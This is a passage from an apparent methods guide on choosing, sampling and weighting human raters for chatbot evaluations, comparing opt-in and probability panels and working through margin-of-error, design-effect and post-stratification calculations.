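| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

After weighting both samples to the census, the researchers found statistically significant differences on 82% of the survey's items. With samples of this size, a gap of about 4 points on a yes-or-no question is statistically significant, so some of those differences may be small, but the gap on banning sentient AI was 9 points. Prolific's participants also showed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. For anyone testing chatbots, the gap in experience may matter most, since two-thirds of the Prolific sample had already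 talked with an AI and most of the other sample had not. People who use chatbots regularly have probably formed expectations of how one should answer.

Measured traits explained very little of the gap in attitudes between Prolific and the commercial panels. Pauketat and colleagues used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups' averages into the part that their measured traits predict and a remainder. Income, politics, exposure to AI and the other traits together accounted for 4% of the gap in moral concern. On a measure of how far people attribute a mind to AI, the commercial panels averaged 45.6 and Prolific 40.6. Based on their traits, Prolific's participants should have scored about 2 points higher than the panels, not 5 points lower, so adjusting for those traits would widen the gap to about 7 points. The same happened on four of the six attitude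 measures. People who join Prolific must also differ in ways the study didn't measure, and researchers cannot correct for those differences by weighting.

A serious limitation of this comparison is that the Ipsos sample is also opt-in. Pauketat and colleagues call it nationally representative, but it was filled to quotas from commercial panels that people volunteer for. In conference slides that quote guidance from AAPOR, the pollsters' association, Langer (2026) notes that "claims of 'representativeness' should be avoided" for panels of volunteers. The 9-point gap means that at least one of the two samples misrepresents Americans' views on sentient AI, but it doesn't show which. Some members of commercial panels agree with almost anything, which could have inflated support for the ban. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because indiscriminate agreement would also have inflated the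 commercial panels' reports of using AI, and those were much lower than Prolific's.

### Representative samples and careful answers

Testers will have trouble finding a single source of raters who are both typical of the public and careful. In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, Stagnaro and colleagues (2026) gave 13,053 people from nine opt-in sources the same survey. They scored each source on how closely its respondents matched the population and on how attentive, honest and diligent they were. Sources that filled demographic quotas matched the population more closely in both demographics and attitudes, but their respondents often took less care.

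Lucid and Forthright, two commercial sources of survey respondents, matched the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES) survey most closely, though in every source, Republicans matched it less closely than the sample as a whole did. Lucid was also among the worst for response quality, while Prolific and Connect, a similar platform, were among the best. Stagnaro and colleagues suggest that phones are part of the reason, since about 70% of respondents on Lucid and Forthright used one, compared with fewer than 10% elsewhere. Phone use matters for rating chatbots because comparing two long responses on a small screen is harder than ticking a box.

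Two simple attention checks at the start of each survey removed many careless respondents without making the samples less representative. Average response quality rose from 0.77 to 0.82 out of 1, and the worst sources improved most. Such checks are worth including when collecting ratings. They may work less well now that respondents can have a chatbot fill in their answers, which few would have done when the surveys ran, from June 2022 to November 2023.

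The less representative samples also hid differences between groups. Americans are more willing to spend money on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare", and this wording effect appeared in all nine samples. Its size varied with people's party, race and age in the more representative samples, but not in the others. This could mislead a test of pluralism. If conservatives recruited from a mostly liberal platform rate responses much as liberals do, the two groups may agree, or the conservatives on that platform may be unusual in the same way as its other users.

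### Errors for young and Hispanic adults

Comparing samples with each other cannot show which is right, so the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, checked six online samples against 28 benchmarks from government surveys and records, such as the share of adults who smoke or receive food stamps. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) reports the results for 29,937 US adults, about 5,000 per sample. Three samples came from panels that recruit members by mailing randomly chosen home addresses. The other three were commercial opt-in samples with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and education. The researchers weighted all six in the same way before checking them.

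In Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, the opt-in samples missed the benchmarks by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the probability panels. The difference was much greater for some groups.

| Average error, in percentage points | Opt-in samples | Probability panels |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 | 3.6 |
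| Black adults | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| High school education or less | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| White adults | 5.8 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Aged 65 and over | 2.6 | 1.7 to 2.6 |

Much of the error seems to come from people who answer "yes" to everything. About 0.1% of US adults received three or four of the government benefits the survey asked about, but 6–9% of respondents in the opt-in samples said they had. The figure was 15–18% among respondents who claimed to be 18 to 29 years old and 16–19% among those who claimed to be Hispanic adults. On average, 19% of Hispanic respondents in the opt-in samples answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 2% in the probability panels.

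Pew's researchers think people who answer carelessly for the reward probably also give false ages and ethnicities, and doubt that young or Hispanic people are less honest. Careless respondents may expect surveys to pay people from hard-to-find groups. The menu for year of birth also began with the most recent years, so claiming to be young took less scrolling. If the researchers are right, a large share of a minority subgroup in an opt-in sample may not belong to that minority. Weighting makes this worse because it gives extra influence to under-represented groups, including anyone who falsely claims to belong to one.

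How much bogus raters distort an evaluation would depend on the form of the question. Suppose that 40% of Hispanic adults find a response acceptable, and that 19% of the "Hispanic" raters are bogus. If the bogus raters say "yes" to everything, the measured share is 51% (0.81 × 40% + 19%), and a minority view looks like a majority view. If raters instead choose between two responses shown in random order, careless clicks split evenly, and a response that 40% of Hispanic adults prefer is measured at 42%. Comparisons are therefore safer than yes-or-no ratings when some raters are careless, although random clicks still make groups look more alike than they are.

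These results do not transfer directly to every rater pool. Pew masked the companies' names but described the three opt-in sources as a marketplace of panels, a single panel and a blend of the two. Prolific vets its participants more heavily and did well on response quality in the comparison of nine sources, so it probably has fewer bogus respondents. The benchmarks also mostly covered facts about people's lives rather than their values. Probability panels are biased too, towards people who are active in public life. All three overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples were within 3 points.

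A demographic match to the census is only weak evidence that a sample from any of these pools is accurate. In an earlier comparison of ten online samples, Pew Research Center found that how closely a sample matched the population on gender, age, race, ethnicity and education did not strongly predict its accuracy.

### Do the gaps matter for judging chatbots?

These differences matter mainly if people from different backgrounds judge model responses differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five prompts with a model's responses and rated every response from 1 to 5 for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from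 a model without safety training, so many were offensive. About three people rated each response.

Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27.9% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, which models the chance of giving a higher rating instead of a lower one, so they are not gaps in percentage points. If they are changes in odds, as is usual for this kind of model, a man would have a 45% chance of rating a response above some level of toxicity where a similar woman has a 50% chance. A Black participant would have a 59% chance of rating a response above some level of emotional awareness where a similar White participant has a 50% chance. Differences of that size are noticeable, but the groups' ratings still overlap a great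 deal.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on each group's ratings separately. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar. Training on women's ratings produced responses about 3 points less toxic than training on men's. The direction of these gaps makes sense if stricter ratings change a model more. Conservatives had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberals had, so their ratings would have changed the models less.

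It is harder to tell whether the groups would notice. GPT-4o-mini scored all the trained models' responses by one standard, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time. Some of the apparent loss of quality could be a difference in taste, because a model trained on conservatives' ratings may score lower by that standard and still suit conservatives better. Finding out would require asking conservatives.

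The way the researchers combined the ratings made more difference than whose ratings they used. Toxicity fell by 24 points when they trained on every individual toxicity rating, but by only 16 when they reduced each response's ratings to a majority vote. Training on every rating gives a model roughly three times as many examples, which could explain the larger drop, but averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 23 points without the extra examples. A developer who recruits a diverse pool and then keeps only the majority label may therefore lose much of the benefit.

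Every rater came from Prolific, so the study compares groups within one paid pool. It shows that the balance of men and women in the pool affects the result, but it cannot show whether Prolific's conservatives rate responses as other conservatives would. The groups for which that question matters most were also small, with 98 participants calling themselves conservative, 110 calling themselves "rather conservative", and 46 aged over 60.

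### How much demographics predict

Researchers disagree about how much demographics help explain individual ratings, and Ali and colleagues' data support both sides. They tested four traits (gender, age, politics and ethnicity) against five kinds of rating and found a significant effect in 7 of the 20 combinations. Chance alone would produce one or a few, so the differences are real, but they appear only for some combinations. Only gender predicted toxicity ratings, and only age predicted helpfulness ratings.

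People in the same group also disagreed with each other a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.35 among White raters, 0.44 among Black raters, and 0.38 among both men and women. Some of that disagreement arises because individuals rate inconsistently. Even so, gender or politics evidently leaves most of a person's judgment unexplained, so a generic conservative rater would poorly represent any particular conservative.

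The pool's composition still matters, because a trait that barely predicts individual choices can shift the pool's average. Suppose two groups each make up half the population. In the first row below, 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 prefer response A. Group membership explains only 1% of the variation in people's choices and doesn't help predict an individual's choice, since A is at least as good a guess as B in both groups. But if group 1 supplies 80% of the raters, the pool overstates support for A by 3 percentage points.

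| Group 1 prefers A | Group 2 prefers A | Variation explained | Population | Pool with 80% from group 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1% | 55% | 58% | 3 points |
| 80% | 30% | 25% | 55% | 70% | 15 points |

The error is the group's excess share of the pool (30 points here) multiplied by the gap between the groups. When demographics predict little, that gap is small, so an unbalanced pool does limited harm and balancing it helps only a little. Even so, a three-point error can decide which of two responses wins a close comparison. A 15-point error would mislead almost anyone, but it requires a trait that divides people as sharply as religion can on some moral questions.

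A balanced pool can also be wrong because people on the platform differ from people of the same age, sex, religion and politics who are not on it. If those on the platform are 8 points less likely to prefer A, the pool is 8 points off even with perfect quotas. Pauketat and colleagues' decomposition suggests that this is the larger problem for attitudes to AI. They measured attitudes, not ratings of responses, so the same may not hold when people compare two answers to a request for a recipe. It seems more likely to hold when the prompt is about AI itself, religion or politics.

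Demographics are weak predictors, so testers have good reason not to treat quotas for age and ethnicity as proof that a pool covers the range of values, and to record religion, politics and experience with chatbots as well. But weak prediction doesn't justify using whatever pool is convenient.

### Contractors and raters outside the United States

The comparisons above with population surveys or official figures cover Mechanical Turk, Prolific and commercial survey panels in the United States. They do not cover rater pools in other countries or the specialist contractors who now supply much of the feedback to AI companies, such as programmers, doctors and lawyers hired to judge answers in their own fields. Ali and colleagues included Germans, but compared them with Americans, not with the German public.

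Contractors may not resemble Prolific's participants. They are probably even more educated, because companies hire them for their education, but we can't infer much from that about whether they are more religious or trust AI more. Their ratings also depend on their employers' instructions. Kirk, Bean and colleagues distinguish projects that give raters detailed rules from those that let raters apply their own idea of a good answer. The more closely raters follow a company's rules, the more their ratings reflect the values of whoever wrote the rules rather than their own. Raters still have some influence under detailed rules, since several of the projects with detailed guidelines had low agreement between raters.

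A company could measure how its contractors differ from the public by asking them ten questions from a national survey. With 400 respondents, the margin of error would be about 5 points, small enough to detect a gap like the 25-point one in religious attendance found on Mechanical Turk. International surveys such as the Integrated Values Survey would provide similar benchmarks in dozens of other countries. To learn whether a difference in values changes which responses people prefer, the company would have to ask both the contractors and a probability sample of the public to judge the same responses.

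## Choosing the target population and drawing the sample

A developer can try to make a chatbot reflect the values of a country's residents, the people who use it, or the people its answers affect. These groups often want different things, so an evaluation's builder has to choose among them before recruiting anyone. The choice determines who is eligible for the sample and what the evaluation's final percentage means.

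### Residents, users and people affected

Suppose landlords ask a chatbot for a letter to a tenant who is two months behind on rent. Response A is a firm demand, and response B offers a payment plan. In a hypothetical country, 10% of adults are landlords, and 70% of them prefer A. Another 30% are tenants, and 20% of them prefer A. Of the remaining 60%, 45% prefer A.

| Target population | Estimand | Result |
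|---|---|---|
| Users | Share of landlords who prefer A | 70% |
| People affected | Share of tenants who prefer A | 20% |
| Residents | Share of all adults who prefer A | 40% |

The result for residents is an average of the groups, with each group counted in proportion to its size. Wu and Bodhwani write this as

P(y) = Σ w_g × P(y | g)

where w_g is group g's share of the population and P(y | g) is the share of that group who give answer y. The formula works only if the groups cover everyone and do not overlap. It would go wrong if the builder counted a landlord who rents their own home in two groups.

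A developer who samples conversations instead of people estimates preferences weighted by how often each person uses the system. If a tenth of the landlords send half of the requests, and 90% of those heavy users prefer A compared with about 68% of the others, then about 70% of landlords prefer A, but 79% of requests come from landlords who do.

The right population depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. A developer who says that a model reflects German values needs a sample of people living in Germany, while one who says that it suits its customers needs a sample of customers. Customers are easier to sample because the company can draw at random from its list of accounts. But anyone who found the chatbot preachy may have left, so a survey of current customers will tend to miss the strongest objections. There is also a good case for surveying people who are affected by a product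 but cannot choose whether others use it, though there is seldom a list of them. If those people are tenants, for example, an evaluator can find them by asking everyone in a general sample whether they rent, but this method gets expensive for rarer groups.

Surveys define "residents" differently. The European Social Survey (2024) covers everyone aged 15 and over who lives in a private dwelling, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. The World Values Survey covers adults who have lived in a private household in the country for six months. Both definitions leave out people in prisons and care homes. The list a survey samples from can narrow the population further. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand* reports that researchers drew the sample from the electoral roll. The roll lists citizens and permanent residents, so the sample excluded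 people on temporary visas.

### Representative raters or diverse raters

A representative pool has roughly the same make-up as the population, while a diverse pool contains a wide range of people, however common or rare they are in the population. AI researchers often ask for both without saying why. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the reason for wanting either depends on the raters' role, and describes three possible roles.

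Raters may be used to apply the designer's judgment to cases the designer has no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers treated raters this way in 2022 when they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with themselves when choosing raters. For this purpose, raters who think like the company's staff are better than a representative pool.

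Raters may instead provide evidence, and who should rate then depends on the question. Raters need expertise to judge whether a medical dose is correct. For judging whether a response could do harm, Coyne favours a diverse pool, because people can often foresee harms to themselves that outsiders miss. To find out what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a song lyric offensive, the obvious method is to draw a proportional sample of that community.

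Finally, raters may have authority, meaning the developer has a reason to follow their decision because of who they are, even if it disagrees. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won a disputed election. These raters must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer must have agreed to let them decide.

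Few rater pools could have that authority. Paid volunteers are not randomly selected, and even when researchers invite people at random, most decline. Jurors, whose authority also comes partly from random selection, hear arguments before they decide, whereas a rater usually just clicks on one of two responses. An evaluation does not need that authority if it only provides evidence about what people think, but the pool should then be representative.

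The best argument for a diverse pool is that a representative one can miss small groups. This matters most for Overton pluralism, where the tester needs to include every view at least once. If 1% of people hold a view, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and bringing that chance down to 5% takes about 300 people. A pool with 100 people from each of ten groups, including small ones, would probably include more of the rare views, but its raw average would not be the population's average.

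A builder can make a sample both diverse and representative by giving members of small groups a higher chance of selection, recording that chance, and weighting the responses to restore the population's proportions. Weighting can't reliably restore those proportions in a diverse pool of volunteers, because their chances of selection are unknown.

The role also determines which raters a builder may remove. Coyne points out that dropping raters who disagree with the designers or with each other defeats the purpose of sampling community opinion. Attention checks, such as "select the third option", should therefore have a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values.

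Some researchers avoid the need for a representative pool by asking raters about other people. *PLURAL* asked 176 Prolific participants in India, Brazil and Japan which of two responses was more typical of values in their country, because representative pools are hard to recruit at that scale. A few well-informed people might answer this accurately, but people can be wrong about their compatriots. And if 70% of a country prefers response A and every rater knows it, they will all choose A, so the data won't show the other 30%.

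### Choosing the groups before seeing the results

Before collecting any ratings, a builder should decide which groups will get their own results. The sample has to include enough people from the smallest of these groups, which determines how large it must be. Chance also produces differences between groups, so a builder who chooses the groups afterwards can pick the differences that look best.

Suppose a builder compares 20 groups of 100 people each, and exactly half of every group prefers A. By chance, the highest measured support in any group would typically be about 59%. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A developer could present that false alarm as a discovery about the group, or quietly drop the groups the model served worst.

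Group definitions also need to be set in advance. A "religious" person could be someone who belongs to a church, attends weekly, or says religion is important in their life. A builder who tries all three definitions and reports the one with the largest gap is also selecting on chance. A dated plan that gives the survey question and cut-off for each group prevents this. The builder can still report a surprising group later if they label it as an unplanned finding and, ideally, check it in a new sample.

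As earlier sections showed, sampling should account for religion, politics and experience with chatbots as well as age and sex. But each added trait multiplies the number of combinations, leaving fewer people in each. *PLURAL* selects 100 survey respondents per country in proportion to sex, four age bands and three levels of education. Those traits make 24 combinations, with about four people in each on average. The sample therefore has the right mix, but too few older women with little education to show what that group thinks. Separate results for women and for older people would not show this either, as Wu and Bodhwani stress. Adding religion, with four categories, would make 96 combinations, with about one person in each.

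A small but important group may need its own survey. In its 2017 wave, the European Values Study ran separate surveys of the Swedish-speaking minority in Finland and the Hungarian minority in Romania.

### Four ways to recruit

| Route | Cost | Who is hard to reach | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel recruited from addresses | High to set up, moderate per survey | People who ignore letters or speak another language | Most people invited never join |
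| Face-to-face national sample | Highest | People rarely at home or in remote places | Slow, and an interviewer's presence can change answers |
| Quota sample of volunteers | Low | People offline | Matches the census but not people's values |
| Opt-in pool without quotas | Lowest | People offline or who have never heard of the platform | Unknown mix of people, fraud |

An address-based panel is probably the best option for a test in which people compare chatbot responses, in countries that have one. The panel company draws addresses at random from a list (the sampling frame), usually the Postal Service's file in the United States, and mails each one an invitation with a small payment. Most members answer on a screen, where they can read two long responses side by side.

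Nonresponse is the main weakness. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 87% of the panel members invited took part (9,750 of 11,184), but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who ignored the original invitation or later left the panel. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, a summary by the US Administration for Children and Families, warns that contacting people at random does not necessarily produce a random sample. If 55% of the 3% who responded preferred A, but only 50% of everyone else did, the survey would overestimate support for A by almost 5 points. If both groups preferred A at the same rate, the low response rate would not bias the estimate. In practice, such panels have had about half the error of opt-in samples, as the previous section described, so inviting people at random evidently still helps.

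Survey companies can try to offset uneven response by inviting more of the people who tend not to join. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel® Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* describes higher selection rates for Hispanic households, young adults and people with less education, though this is the vendor's own account. Ipsos also sells opt-in samples, so a buyer should check whether they are being offered KnowledgePanel or an opt-in sample.

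### How the values surveys work

Face-to-face surveys begin with a random selection of people or homes, and an interviewer visits each one. The rules of the European Social Survey are a good model. National teams should use a register of named people if there is one, then a list of addresses. If neither exists, someone other than the interviewer must walk through selected areas and list the dwellings, because an interviewer might be tempted to list convenient homes. The rules forbid quotas. They also forbid substituting a neighbour for someone who does not respond, because people who are easy to find at home differ from people who are not.

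In their latest completed rounds, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study also relied mostly on face-to-face interviews, although Canada's survey was online and the United States used the web and telephone. Both asked each country for a sample as informative as 1,200 randomly chosen people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than 2 million inhabitants. The World Values Survey required 1,500 in large and diverse countries such as China and Brazil. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay were exceptions and planned smaller samples.

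The two datasets that combine the European Values Study (EVS) and the World Values Survey (WVS) are easy to confuse. European Values Study's *Integrated Values Surveys (IVS) 1981-2022* describes a file with 666,907 respondents from 466 surveys in 118 countries and territories. It merges five EVS waves with seven WVS waves and keeps only questions that appeared more than once. European Values Study's *Joint EVS/WVS Dataset 2017-2022* describes a smaller file that covers only the latest round, with more than 150,000 respondents in about 90 countries and regions. *PLURAL* calls its source the Integrated Values Survey, but its count of 156,658 respondents matches the smaller file. Researchers who use the larger file should select the years they need, or they will mix answers from 1981 with answers from 2022.

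A builder can use these surveys to find out which values divide a country and how large each group is. The builder still has to recruit raters to judge chatbot responses, but this may become easier as survey organizations move online. The European Social Survey will replace in-person interviews with web and paper questionnaires from its 2027/28 round, according to its *Round 12 Survey Specification published*. Switzerland's part of the 2026 European Values Study is online only, but the Swiss team still selects people at random from an official register, according to FORS's *EVS in a nutshell*. Combining random selection with online responses would suit a test of chatbots well.

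### Quota samples and opt-in pools

A quota sample can include the right number of women over 65, but the quota does not control which ones volunteer. The main attraction of quota samples is their low cost. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) reports that, according to a representative, one platform recommends paying participants at least $8 an hour, or 67 cents for a five-minute survey.

Buyers of survey samples often cannot tell how the company recruited participants. One company told Langer that it recruited "by invitation", which turned out to include a banner advertisement on social media. Many companies also use routers, programs that ask a few screening questions and send each person to one of several surveys. If a router sends regular churchgoers to a survey about religious charities, the next survey will have too few of them without its builder knowing.

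Fraud is a growing problem. One research team that Langer cites found signs of AI-generated answers in 6% to about 20% of cases on most of the panels it examined, and in 41% on one. Such answers are especially damaging to an evaluation of chatbots, because the "human" ratings may come from a chatbot. Clients have few ways to check for fraud. In 2024 the polling company YouGov ran surveys for the Bible Society that appeared to show a revival of churchgoing among young adults in Britain. YouGov later apologized for not switching on some of its quality controls.

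Opt-in samples still have good uses. ACF recommends them for exploratory research, which could include collecting opinions before writing candidate responses. They can also work for experiments. *Maximize Power*, a study of low-, medium- and high-priced quota samples in Germany, found that price mattered less for experiments than people commonly assume. If a developer randomly assigns people to two versions of a model, a cheap sample may correctly show which version people like more. But it provides weaker evidence of how large the difference is in the population or which groups it affects.

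### People offline and speakers of minority languages

An online-only sample excludes people without internet access, who may have quite different expectations of an AI system. Panel companies have two main ways to include them. Ipsos gives tablets and mobile data to households that lack them, while Pew Research Center interviewed 286 of its 9,750 respondents by phone. Phone interviews work poorly for comparing chatbot responses, because reading two 200-word responses aloud takes almost three minutes and the listener has to remember the first while hearing the second.

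Paper works better, and many people choose it. In the first half of 2026, SSRS, a US survey company, ran a national survey for Pew in which people could answer online, on paper or by phone. The response rate was 30%, and of the 5,511 respondents, 49% used paper, 45% the web and 6% the phone. These figures suggest that an online-only survey loses people who would have answered on paper. They do not show how many Americans are offline, since many of those who used paper surely have internet access. A builder could print ten pairs of responses in a booklet, though the survey would take longer.

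A survey's choice of languages can exclude people who are formally part of the target population. The World Values Survey required a translation into any language spoken by at least 15% of a country's population, while the European Values Study set the threshold at 5%. Under the 15% rule, a national team need not translate the questionnaire for a language group that makes up 10% of the country. Members of that group must answer in a second language or not at all, and those who can answer are probably younger, more educated and more urban than the rest. The two US panels described above use English and Spanish, so they also exclude people who speak only Chinese or Vietnamese.

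An evaluation of chatbots also needs translated prompts and responses. If the budget does not allow that, the builder can narrow the claim to "adults who can read English or Spanish". In countries without good panels, even an opt-in sample may not be available. *PLURAL* had to drop Malaysia and Zimbabwe from its human evaluation because Prolific had too few participants there.

### How many people

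The margin-of-error formula from the first section, solved for the sample size, gives

n = 0.25 × (1.96 / margin)²

A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 385 people. Each group that gets its own result needs that many, so a sample large enough for a country can be far too small for its minorities. A random sample of 1,000 people will include about 30 members of a group that makes up 3% of the population, which gives a margin of 18 points for that group. If 60% of those 30 people prefer A, the true figure for the group could be anywhere from about 42% to 78%.

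| Members of the group | Margin of error | Total sample needed for a 3% group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 points | 3,300 |
| 385 | 5 points | 12,800 |
| 1,068 | 3 points | 35,600 |

Comparing two groups takes more people in each group than describing one group with the same precision. The difference between two groups of 385 has a margin of error of about 7 points, and reducing that to 5 points takes about 770 people in each group. These figures assume a simple random sample. They would be misleading for an opt-in sample because they leave out the error caused by who chose to volunteer.

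Oversampling means selecting more members of a small group than its share of the population. A builder who needs 385 people from the 3% group can interview 1,000 people from the whole population, which yields about 30, and then 355 more from the group. That takes 1,355 interviews instead of 12,800. The extra interviews hardly improve the national estimate, because the group counts for only 3% of it after weighting. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey of 3,524 people that oversampled non-Hispanic Asian adults.

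To oversample a group, the builder has to find its members. This is easy with a survey panel that already has its participants' backgrounds on record, and New Zealand's electoral roll identifies Māori voters. Without such a list, the builder must put a screening question to about 12,800 people to find 385 members of a group that makes up 3% of the population. Sampling neighbourhoods where many members live requires fewer interviews. If half of the group lives in areas with 5% of the population, members make up 30% of the people there, and about 1,300 screening interviews are enough. But members who live among their own community may be more religious or more traditional than those who don't, so the builder should also recruit some from other areas.

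The number of invitations needed depends on the response rate. Getting 385 answers takes about 440 invitations if 87% of people respond, and about 1,280 if 30% do. *Optimal Stratified Sampling for Probability-Based Online Panels*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, presents a model for dividing a sample among groups according to their past response rates and the cost of surveying them.

### More raters or more ratings per rater

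As the previous section explained, many ratings from one person are less informative than the same number from different people. Face-to-face surveys have a similar problem with neighbours, who tend to resemble each other. The European Social Survey therefore sets its targets in effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give the same precision. A country whose interviewers visit clusters of nearby homes has to conduct more interviews to reach the same target.

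For ratings, the loss depends on the correlation between two ratings by the same person, ρ. It is 0 if one rating is no guide to the next, and 1 if each person always answers the same way. With m ratings from each person,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective number of ratings is the total number divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0.2, 4,000 ratings from 400 people have a design effect of 2.8 and are equivalent to about 1,430 independent ratings. The same number of ratings from 100 people is equivalent to only about 450.

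If recruiting were free, the best plan would be one rating per person. Because it costs money, there is a best number of ratings per rater in between. It depends on the cost of recruiting someone, c₁, and the cost of each rating, c₂:

m = √( (c₁ / c₂) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

Suppose recruiting a person costs $10, each rating costs $1, and ρ is 0.2. The formula gives 6.3, or about six ratings per person. The table shows what a budget of $8,000 would buy.

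| Ratings per rater | Raters | Total ratings | Effective ratings | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 727 | 727 | 727 | 3.6 points |
| 6 | 500 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 266 | 5,320 | 1,108 | 2.9 points |
| 40 | 160 | 6,400 | 727 | 3.6 points |

With 40 ratings per person, the builder collects almost nine times as many ratings as with one per person but learns no more. The best number of ratings per person falls as the correlation rises, from about 14 if ρ is 0.05 to about three if ρ is 0.5. Correlations are probably higher when all the prompts concern one divisive subject than when they cover many topics, but a builder should measure ρ in a pilot study.

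These margins apply to an average over all the prompts, such as how often people prefer one model to another. The margin for a single prompt depends on how many people rated that prompt. If the builder spreads 3,000 ratings over 60 prompts, each gets 50, and its margin is 14 points. Getting the margin down to 5 points takes 385 ratings per prompt, so 3,000 ratings would cover only seven prompts.

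Collecting more ratings from each person cannot make up for having too few people from a small group. A random sample of 500 raters includes about 15 members of a group that is 3% of the population. If ratings from the same person have a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, even unlimited ratings from those 15 people would give only as much information as 75 independent ratings, for a margin of error of 11 points.

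## Weighting the sample to match the population

Even a carefully drawn sample rarely matches the population's proportions. The builder may have deliberately recruited extra members of a small group, and some kinds of people decline to take part more often than others. Weighting can correct the proportions afterwards. It works well on imbalances the builder created, because the builder knows exactly how large they are, but much less well on imbalances that arise because some people volunteer and others don't.

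### Design weights

In a probability sample, each person's starting weight is one divided by their chance of selection, π:

design weight = 1 / π

A rater's weight is the number of people in the population whom the rater represents. The oversample in the previous section had 385 members of a group that makes up 3% of a country, and 970 other people. Suppose the country has 10 million adults. Each group member had about a 1 in 779 chance of being selected, and everyone else had a 1 in 10,000 chance, so their weights are 779 and 10,000. If 60% of the group and 45% of everyone else prefer response A, the raw average is 49.3%, because the group supplies 28% of the raters. The weighted average is 45.5%, which matches the population.

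An opt-in sample has no design weights because nobody knows each person's chance of selection. The simplest solution is to give everyone a starting weight of 1. A more ambitious one is to estimate the chances, which survey researchers call propensity weighting. Sen and Lahiri (2024), in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, describe a version that compares the opt-in sample with a probability sample. A statistical model uses traits recorded in both samples to estimate how likely each kind of person was to join the opt-in one, and each person's weight is one divided by that estimate. If churchgoers were half as likely to join as otherwise similar people, each churchgoing rater gets twice the weight of a similar rater who doesn't attend church.

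Weighting people by the inverse of their estimated chance of being sampled is risky when that chance is small. If the model estimates someone's chance as 1 in 5,000 when it was really 1 in 1,000, that person gets five times the weight they should.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification needs no chances of selection. The builder sorts raters into groups whose true sizes are known and gives everyone in group g the weight

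w_g = P_g / S_g

where P_g is the group's share of the population and S_g is its share of the sample. The religious attendance figures for Mechanical Turk and the US public make a good example. Suppose 1,000 raters compare two responses, with hypothetical levels of support for response A.

| | Share of raters | Share of population | Weight | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend services | 29.4% | 54.9% | 1.87 | 70% |
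| Do not attend | 70.6% | 45.1% | 0.64 | 40% |

Without weights, 48.8% of the raters prefer A, so B wins narrowly. With weights, support for A is 56.5% and A wins.

The weighted figure is right only if attenders in the pool answer as attenders in the population would. Suppose 80% of attenders in the population prefer A, but those who work on Mechanical Turk are less devout than the rest. True support is then 62%, and the weighted estimate is 5.5 points too low. The error would not be detectable from the ratings, because the pool contains only the less devout attenders. The weights would be the same, the weighted sample would still match the population's attendance rate, and the margin of error would be no wider.

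### What weights cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish provided the usual formula for the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = n / (1 + CV²)

CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the attendance example, CV² is 0.313, so the 1,000 raters are as informative as about 761 equally weighted raters, and the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.6 points. If each person rates several responses, weighting further reduces an effective sample size already lowered by repeated ratings. The previous section's plan of 500 raters with six ratings each gave 1,500 effective ratings, and these weights would reduce that to about 1,140.

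Kish's formula uses only the weights, not the answers, so it can be badly wrong. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* (Zipf and Valliant, 2025) gives the example of 50 hospitals selected with chances proportional to their number of beds, to estimate total spending. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of only eight. But larger hospitals spend more, so selecting them more often was efficient, and a formula that accounts for this gives about 70. For the attendance example, using the spread of answers within each group gives an effective size of about 864 instead of 761. The difference is small enough that Kish's figure is a reasonable, slightly pessimistic default.

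The formula also gives one figure for the whole sample, but weighting reduces precision more for some estimates than for others. In the oversample above, the national estimate from 1,355 raters is about as precise as one from 1,030 equally weighted raters. The 385 members of the small group all have the same weight, so an estimate for that group alone loses no precision.

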